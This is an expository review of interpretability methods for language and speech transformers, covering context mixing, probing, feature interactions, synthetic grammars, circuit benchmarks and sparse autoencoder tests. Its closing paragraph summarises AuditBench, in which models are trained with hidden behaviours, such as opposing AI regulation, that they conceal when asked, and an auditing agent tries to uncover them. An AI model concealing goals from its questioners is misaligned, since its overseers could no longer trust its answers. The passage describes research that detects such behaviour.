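The test of Value Zeroing on BERT used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". With "do" masked, the model had to choose between "do" and "does". Only the cue word "pictures" determines the answer. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning (further training on the task), so it must be getting the subject's number (singular or plural) from the sentence.

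They first measured how much of the masked position's score each method assigned to the cue word. Value Zeroing assigned the cue word more than the other context-mixing methods did across the layers, while raw attention did worse than random scores. This shows that Value Zeroing is plausible. It is also some evidence of faithfulness, because the sentences contain only one useful word.

The authors next compared these cue scores, layer by layer, with the results of a probe for grammatical number at the masked position. The rank correlation was 0.65 for the original BERT and 0.64 for the fine-tuned one. For three gradient methods it ranged from −0.77 to −1.00, and the authors concluded that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

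That conclusion is too strong. Number information accumulates at the masked position, so the probe does better in higher layers. The gradient scores measure how much the final answer still depends on the vector at the cue word's position, and that dependence should fall once the information has moved to the masked position. We would therefore expect a gradient method that works to show a strongly negative correlation. Value Zeroing measures how much information moves in a given layer, so it should follow increases in the probe's score more closely than the score itself. The paper has some evidence of this. The fine-tuned model's probe score jumps at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also finds more use of the cue. I find this evidence more convincing than the correlations.

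The third test combined the scores from all layers, using rollout's matrix multiplication, and compared them with blank-out scores. Value Zeroing reached 0.26 on the original model and 0.31 on the fine-tuned one, the highest of all the methods. Attention rollout scored −0.10 and −0.07. In 2020 it had scored 0.71 on the same kind of task and with the same kind of comparison, but on a small model trained from scratch, and that success did not carry over to BERT.

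Rank correlation gives every word's position the same importance, but only one word matters in these sentences, so Value Zeroing's correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 may be better than they sound. If a method always ranked the cue first, in agreement with blank-out, and put the other words in random order, its expected correlation for a sentence of n tokens would be 3/(n + 1), or 0.27 for ten tokens. Value Zeroing's figures are close to this, but they don't prove that it always finds the cue. A test of how often the top-ranked words agree would have been more informative.

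Blank-out and Value Zeroing also both remove something and measure the change. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that removal-based tests favour removal-based methods, because both put the model in unnatural situations. The two overlap only partly, since blank-out replaces a word at the input and Value Zeroing zeroes its value vector inside a layer, but the overlap could explain some of Value Zeroing's lead.

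*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also rejects gradients as a standard for judging other methods, because different gradient methods often disagree, and it lists the 2020 paper among the studies that relied on them. Most of the 2020 results on verb number still stand because they also rest on blank-out. The sentiment results lose their support because they were checked only against gradients, and their near-zero correlations could come from a flaw in either the gradients or the scores compared with them. Researchers have not settled whether gradients are reliable, and Ferrando and colleagues point to studies in which gradient methods did better than others on tests of faithfulness. The 2023 paper instead uses controlled tasks where researchers know in advance which word has to matter.

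### Homophones in speech

In French, "livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a speech recognition model transcribing "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") can only tell from "les" that the noun needs a final s. For *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 such recordings in which all five of their models had correctly transcribed both the cue (here "les") and the target ("livres"). Speech models divide audio into short frames, about 19 per word in this data, so they zeroed the values of all the cue's frames together and averaged the effect over the target's frames.

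Two of the models have only an encoder, which processes the audio and produces the transcription directly. In one of them, XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the target in layers 10, 12 and 15, and a probe for number improved sharply around layer 10. The other three are versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which adds a decoder that generates the text token by token and can use the tokens it has already produced. In the largest Whisper model, the spoken cue contributed little within the encoder, but the written cue contributed a lot within the decoder.

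The probe was not useful for studying the decoder. It was almost always right, but it was also very accurate on a decoder with random weights, presumably because it could detect the written word itself.

The researchers then removed the cue and measured the models' confidence in the target word. Silencing "les" in the audio lowered confidence considerably in the encoder-only models but hardly at all in Whisper. Replacing the written "les" with an unknown-word symbol lowered Whisper's confidence considerably. Whisper still needs the sound of "les" to write the word, but once it has written it, the written word is enough to settle the spelling of "livres".

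This supports Value Zeroing better than the correlations on BERT do, because the scores implied that removing the same word in different places would affect the two kinds of model differently, and it did. The study covers only single-cue sentences that every model got right, so it doesn't show how the models weigh conflicting cues or what goes wrong when they make mistakes.

### Methods built for transformers

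In a 2024 conference tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues), Zuidema and his co-presenters argued for methods that use the transformer's architecture. They said that general-purpose methods, such as probing, removing inputs and attributing predictions to features, often give conflicting results that are unstable in a new domain. They covered context mixing and circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, which researchers look for with interventions. Underline's *Willem Zuidema* page lists conference presentations on both topics, including the search for gender-bias components in GPT-2.

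The evidence for Value Zeroing itself comes largely from probing and removing inputs. If those methods are unreliable, so is some of the support for the transformer-specific ones. Agreement between the two kinds of methods on a controlled task is still some evidence, because there the researchers also know which word should matter.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to raw attention weights but drop the assumption that every head is equally informative. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of the input s as

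score(s) = Σ θ_lh a_lh(s)

where a_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to s while the model generates its answer, and θ_lh is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of the input 32 times from each, and fitted θ to predict how the probability of the model's answer would change. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new example takes less than half the time of a single run.

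AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average over heads. It roughly matched a method that removes parts of the input many times for every new example. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, the plain average did badly and AT2 still did well. This suggests that attention weights contain useful information that can be lost by averaging over heads, as Abnar and Zuidema did. AT2 does not trace that information through the layers, so it predicts which parts of the input matter without explaining how they reach the output.

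AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removal and is tested mainly on the same task, so the circularity is more direct than in Value Zeroing's case. This is not a problem for someone who wants a substitute for removal that takes less compute, but it makes AT2 weaker evidence about the model's mechanism. One result doesn't depend on predicting the effects of removal. Using AT2 to cut less important passages from the material for a question-answering task improved the models' answers.

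### Speech models in 2025 and 2026

In his recent papers on speech, Zuidema again studies what the vectors contain, with more attention to how the choice of measure affects the answer. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 on 831 hours of Dutch. They compared it with versions trained on 960 hours of English and on 100,000 hours of speech in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch.

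Probes trained to recognise Dutch speech sounds showed a clear advantage for the Dutch model, but distances between the vectors showed a much smaller one. The researchers suggest that the Dutch-specific information occupies a small part of the space, so a probe can find it but it has little effect on overall distances. After fine-tuning for transcription, the Dutch model got 10.4% of words wrong on held-out recordings from the same collection, the multilingual one 12.7% and the English one 21.5%. The difference the probes found was therefore probably useful, although fine-tuning can also teach a model to use information it did not use before.

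Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare even within one model. In *Beyond Decodability*, Zuidema's collaborators Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from Wav2Vec2's vectors with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker shapes the vectors more. They reversed the probe, predicting the vectors from a set of known features, and left out one feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction got. This also helps separate the effects of overlapping features, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In their tests on speech and text models, grammatical and lexical features each explained something that the other did not. However, a reversed probe, like an ordinary one, cannot show what the model uses.

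De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, followed nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, through the training of six Dutch models. They compared these models with a Wav2Vec2 model trained on environmental sounds, which is a stricter control than an untrained network because it has also learned to represent audio. In one of the six models, the sixth layer scored no higher than this baseline on parts of speech and sentence structure. Without the comparison, readers might have taken those scores as evidence that the model had learned Dutch grammar.

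In the Wav2Vec2 model that the authors describe in most detail, most linguistic scores overtook the baseline after about 10,000 training steps. Parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and sentence structure about 50,000. This order alone does not establish that the model has to learn words before it can learn syntax. The authors call their evidence observational and propose suppressing information about word forms during training to see what happens to syntax.

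## Testing methods on data with a known source

If a probe finds no trace of a grammatical rule in a language model, the model may not have learned the rule, the probe may have missed it, or the researchers may have been wrong to assume that fluent English requires it. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) pointed out in *Transparency at the Source* that researchers working with natural text have no standard for choosing between these explanations, because nobody knows the process that generated the text.

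The agreement sentences used to test Value Zeroing partly avoid this problem, since only one word can determine the verb's form, but they cover a single rule. The 2016 arithmetic language had a fully known source but was much simpler than English. In two studies published in 2023, Jumelet and Zuidema trained networks on text from a known grammar, using tiny formal languages in one and a language closer to English in the other.

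### Feature interactions

Most attribution methods give each word its own score, which hides how words work together. A feature interaction is the part of two inputs' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a network gives a string a score of 1 if its first two symbols are the same and 0 otherwise. It gives "aabcb" a 1. Changing the first symbol to b lowers the score to 0, and so does changing the second, but changing both brings it back to 1. The interaction is the original score, minus the score after each single change, plus the score after both:

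1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2

If the two symbols contributed independently, the result would be 0.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema tested which methods can recover such interactions. They trained small LSTMs (20 hidden units) to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until the networks made no errors on the training or test data. They reasoned that only a network that has learned the rule can be perfect, so a faithful method should find the strongest interactions between the symbols the rule connects. Besides the identity rule in the example, they used palindromes and a language of nested round and square brackets.

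The methods measure interactions between symbols differently. Group ablation replaces both symbols in a pair and compares the output before and after. Archipelago keeps the pair and replaces everything else. Two indices based on Shapley values average the interaction over all combinations of the other symbols. Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one. These derivatives measure how the output's sensitivity to one symbol depends on another.

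All of these methods need a baseline, something to replace a removed symbol. The scores below are average relative ranks. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the correct partner first, and random rankings give about 0.5.

| Method | Identity rule: zeros | Identity rule: well-formed strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Palindromes: well-formed strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
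| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The baseline matters at least as much as the method. Replacing symbols with zeros, a common default, never gave a perfect score. The best baseline for brackets replaces each bracket with the other type. Changing one bracket of a matching pair breaks the string and changing both repairs it, so the pair stands out. But designing such a baseline requires knowing the rules of the language. A more general option is to sample replacements that fit the symbols still present. With this baseline, the two Shapley indices scored 0.99 on brackets.

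The paper's conclusion that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" is true for brackets and palindromes but not for the identity rule, where both methods scored 1.00 with a suitable baseline (for Archipelago, ill-formed strings).

### What perfect accuracy guarantees

Perfect accuracy on the bracket language guarantees less than the authors assumed. They made each ill-formed string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network could therefore have scored 100% by counting brackets and ignoring nesting.

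The results suggest that the LSTM had learned more than counting. Changing the type of the first and last brackets in "()()" gives "[)(]", which is badly nested but has balanced counts. A network that only counted brackets would treat this string like the well-formed "[]()", and the methods could not then have picked out the correct partner so reliably. Testing the network on such strings directly would have been simpler.

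Even networks known to have learned the nesting rule can apply it in different ways. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets. Models with at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, which usually did not resemble the stack expected from a textbook solution. The researchers also proved that one layer's attention can be nearly random without harming the network's predictions.

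This matters less for interaction methods than for probes or attention plots, because an interaction score describes how the output depends on the inputs, and the rule largely determines that. The rule does not determine what the network does between input and output, just as the correct answers to the arithmetic problems fit both the recursive and the cumulative strategy.

### From brackets to English

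Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and the word it grammatically depends on. Group ablation with a padding symbol as the baseline scored highest, at 0.76.

The baselines ranked differently on English than on brackets. Zeros, which did badly on brackets, gave group ablation and the Shapley indices 0.70 to 0.75 on English. Sampling all the missing words together gave these methods 0.92 to 0.95 on brackets but only 0.49 to 0.70 on English. The paper suggests that either results on small languages do not carry over to large models, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than expected. It calls the difficulty of carrying such results over the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

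So the ambiguity the study was meant to remove remains. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found that words closer together in a sentence's grammatical structure interact more strongly, and that this pattern is clearer in BERT than in GPT-2. Here too, without a known answer, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the measure.

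### A grammar with 2.5 million rules

*Transparency at the Source* tries to narrow the gap by using a much larger language. The language comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. One rule might rewrite a sentence as a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might rewrite a noun as "dog".

Jumelet and Zuidema derived the grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. A simple grammar would record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs are more likely than cats to bark. They therefore used a procedure that repeatedly splits grammatical categories into narrower ones and keeps the splits that make the original sentences considerably more probable. This turned 96 categories into 718 and produced 2.5 million rules, most of which generate individual words. They then generated 7.5 million training sentences from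 the grammar.

Because the grammar assigns every word an exact probability, it also sets a limit on how well any model can predict the text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(w_i | context))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to the word that occurred. A model that always divides its probability equally among k words, including the one that occurs, has a perplexity of k. Suppose that in some context the next word is "door" 75% of the time and "window" 25% of the time. A model that gives the words these probabilities has an expected perplexity of 1.75. A model that gives each word 50% has 2, and an overconfident one that gives "door" 90% and "window" 10% has 1.92. The true probabilities give the lowest expected perplexity, so the grammar's own perplexity is a lower bound for any model.

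The calculation depends on what the model can see. For a left-to-right model, one divides the probability of the sentence up to and including the word by the probability of the sentence up to the word before. A masked model sees the words on both sides of a gap, and for this case the authors derived a new formula:

P(word | rest) = Σ_c P(word | c) P(c | rest)

The sum runs over all the categories c that the missing word could have. The context determines how likely each category is, and the category determines how likely each word is.

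They trained small versions of well-known transformers, with 10 to 16 million parameters. The table gives the best model of each kind, with the perplexity of the same architecture when trained on the 500,000 original sentences:

| Training task | Lower bound | Best model | Gap | Trained on original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 63.9 | 71.1 (DeBERTa) | 11% | 41.1 |
| Left to right | 183.1 | 192.8 (GPT-2) | 5% | 115.0 |

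Because the source of the data is known, a perplexity of 71.1 can be compared with a lower bound to see how much the model still had to learn, which would not be possible with natural text. The left-to-right models learned more slowly but came closer to their bound, although their task is harder. The 5% is less certain than the 11%, because the algorithm for the left-to-right bound was so slow that only 1,100 word probabilities were used.

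### The part-of-speech probe

Jumelet and Zuidema also probed the DeBERTa model for parts of speech. The probe was right about 90% of the time on words that did not occur in its training set, so it could not have succeeded by memorising each word's usual tag.

For each word, they then compared the probability that the probe gave to the correct part of speech with the distance between the model's probability for the word and the grammar's. The rank correlation was −0.51, so the probe tended to do worse where the model's probability was further from the grammar's. They concluded that representing part-of-speech information is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance".

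A correlation cannot establish that. The probe's success also correlated at 0.54 with the grammar's own probability for the word, so the probe does better on more predictable words. If the model also strays less on those words, predictability alone could produce much of the −0.51. The paper does not control for this or intervene on the model.

The formula for masked words gives a better argument. In this grammar, the context affects a missing word only through the word's category, so an ideal model has to predict as if it were weighing the categories. But it doesn't have to store them in a form that a linear probe can read, and the grammar's 718 categories are much finer than ordinary parts of speech. One could test the claim by erasing part-of-speech information from the hidden states and measuring how much further the predictions move from the grammar's. The known source would help here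 because it supplies the correct probability for every word.

The known grammar rules out the third explanation for a negative result, since its rules certainly shaped the data. It also helps with the first, because researchers can check whether the model's probabilities follow a rule. But a model can match the grammar's probabilities without following its steps, so a method that fails to find those steps may still be correct. The paper's claim of "much stronger guarantees" therefore applies more to the patterns a model has learned than to how it computes with them.

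### What the synthetic text loses

The generated text resembles English in its word frequencies, but many sentences, such as "It met Calvin's lips and closed the wind," make no sense. Models trained on the original sentences reached much lower perplexities, even though they had only a fifteenth as many sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema concede that the grammar has lost cues that natural text contains, but they do not establish which ones.

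The loss also seems to affect what the models learn. In BERT, the upper layers appear to encode sentence-level meaning. In the model trained on synthetic text, part-of-speech information stayed just as easy to decode in the upper layers. The authors attribute this to the text's greater reliance on syntax. A method that works well on this model could therefore do worse on one trained on natural text.

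The second study did not use the interaction methods from the first. In his thesis, Jumelet calls combining the two a natural next step and suggests varying the grammar's complexity to see when explanations stop being faithful. He also writes that the choice of feature interactions "may have been suboptimal", since methods that work on a model's components might have fewer problems with faithfulness.

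### Building in the mechanism

Without a known answer, researchers have to rely on measures of faithfulness that may be flawed. In the doctoral thesis *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026), Kamp found that common measures can pick up unintended effects, especially when the model performs poorly.

Some researchers have therefore gone further than Jumelet and Zuidema by fixing the mechanism as well as the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to compile a program into a network's weights, and the other is to use interventions during training to make a network follow a chosen algorithm. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test models, combines the two so that its networks follow a known program but have more natural weights than compiled networks.

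In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They used it to compare methods for finding circuits. They also ran the methods on ordinary models, where the correct circuit is unknown, and measured how much the behaviour of the circuit alone differed from that of the full model.

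| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

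The first column shows the chance that a method scores a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients does well in all three columns. Edge activation patching, which swaps the signal on one connection at a time, is the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also note that testing connections separately can miss their joint effects.

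Neither kind of test is clearly better. The known-circuit column comes from only one model, and random scores got 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5. The other columns favour methods that intervene the same way the test does, much as blank-out scores may favour Value Zeroing.

More models with known circuits would help, but they are hard to make. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended InterpBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, but only 8 of their 30 new candidates passed a check that the trained model still reproduced its program. They note that there is no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer.

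### Where synthetic and real results agree

The best support for this approach comes from tests of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions correspond to the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, all four explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look respectable, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%.

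They then used real language models, where the features are unknown, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were largely random. The random versions did almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits of the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). This confirms that good scores are weak evidence that the ordinary autoencoders found the right features, though it does not prove that they found the wrong ones.

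In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features, and reproduced several problems that researchers had seen in real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used this data to check the measures used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. At some settings, a standard measure of how well an autoencoder helps remove spurious correlations gave better autoencoders lower scores. The same measure fell as training went on with Google's Gemma-2-2B, so the fault was not limited to artificial data. Chanin could not check two other measures this way because they depend on concepts from natural language.

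These results support Jumelet and Zuidema's case for testing methods where the answer is known, mainly because such tests expose methods and measures that do not work. If a method fails when the answer is known, there needs to be a good explanation for why it should succeed elsewhere. There is much less evidence that success on these tests carries over to other cases.

A different approach is to plant a behaviour in an ordinary language model. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, which they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent trying to discover these behaviours did best with tools that only query the model, although tools that inspect the model's internal values sometimes helped. Behaviours planted by training on synthetic documents were easier for the agent to find than those planted by training on demonstrations. *Would this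 change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of test and says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that nobody planted.
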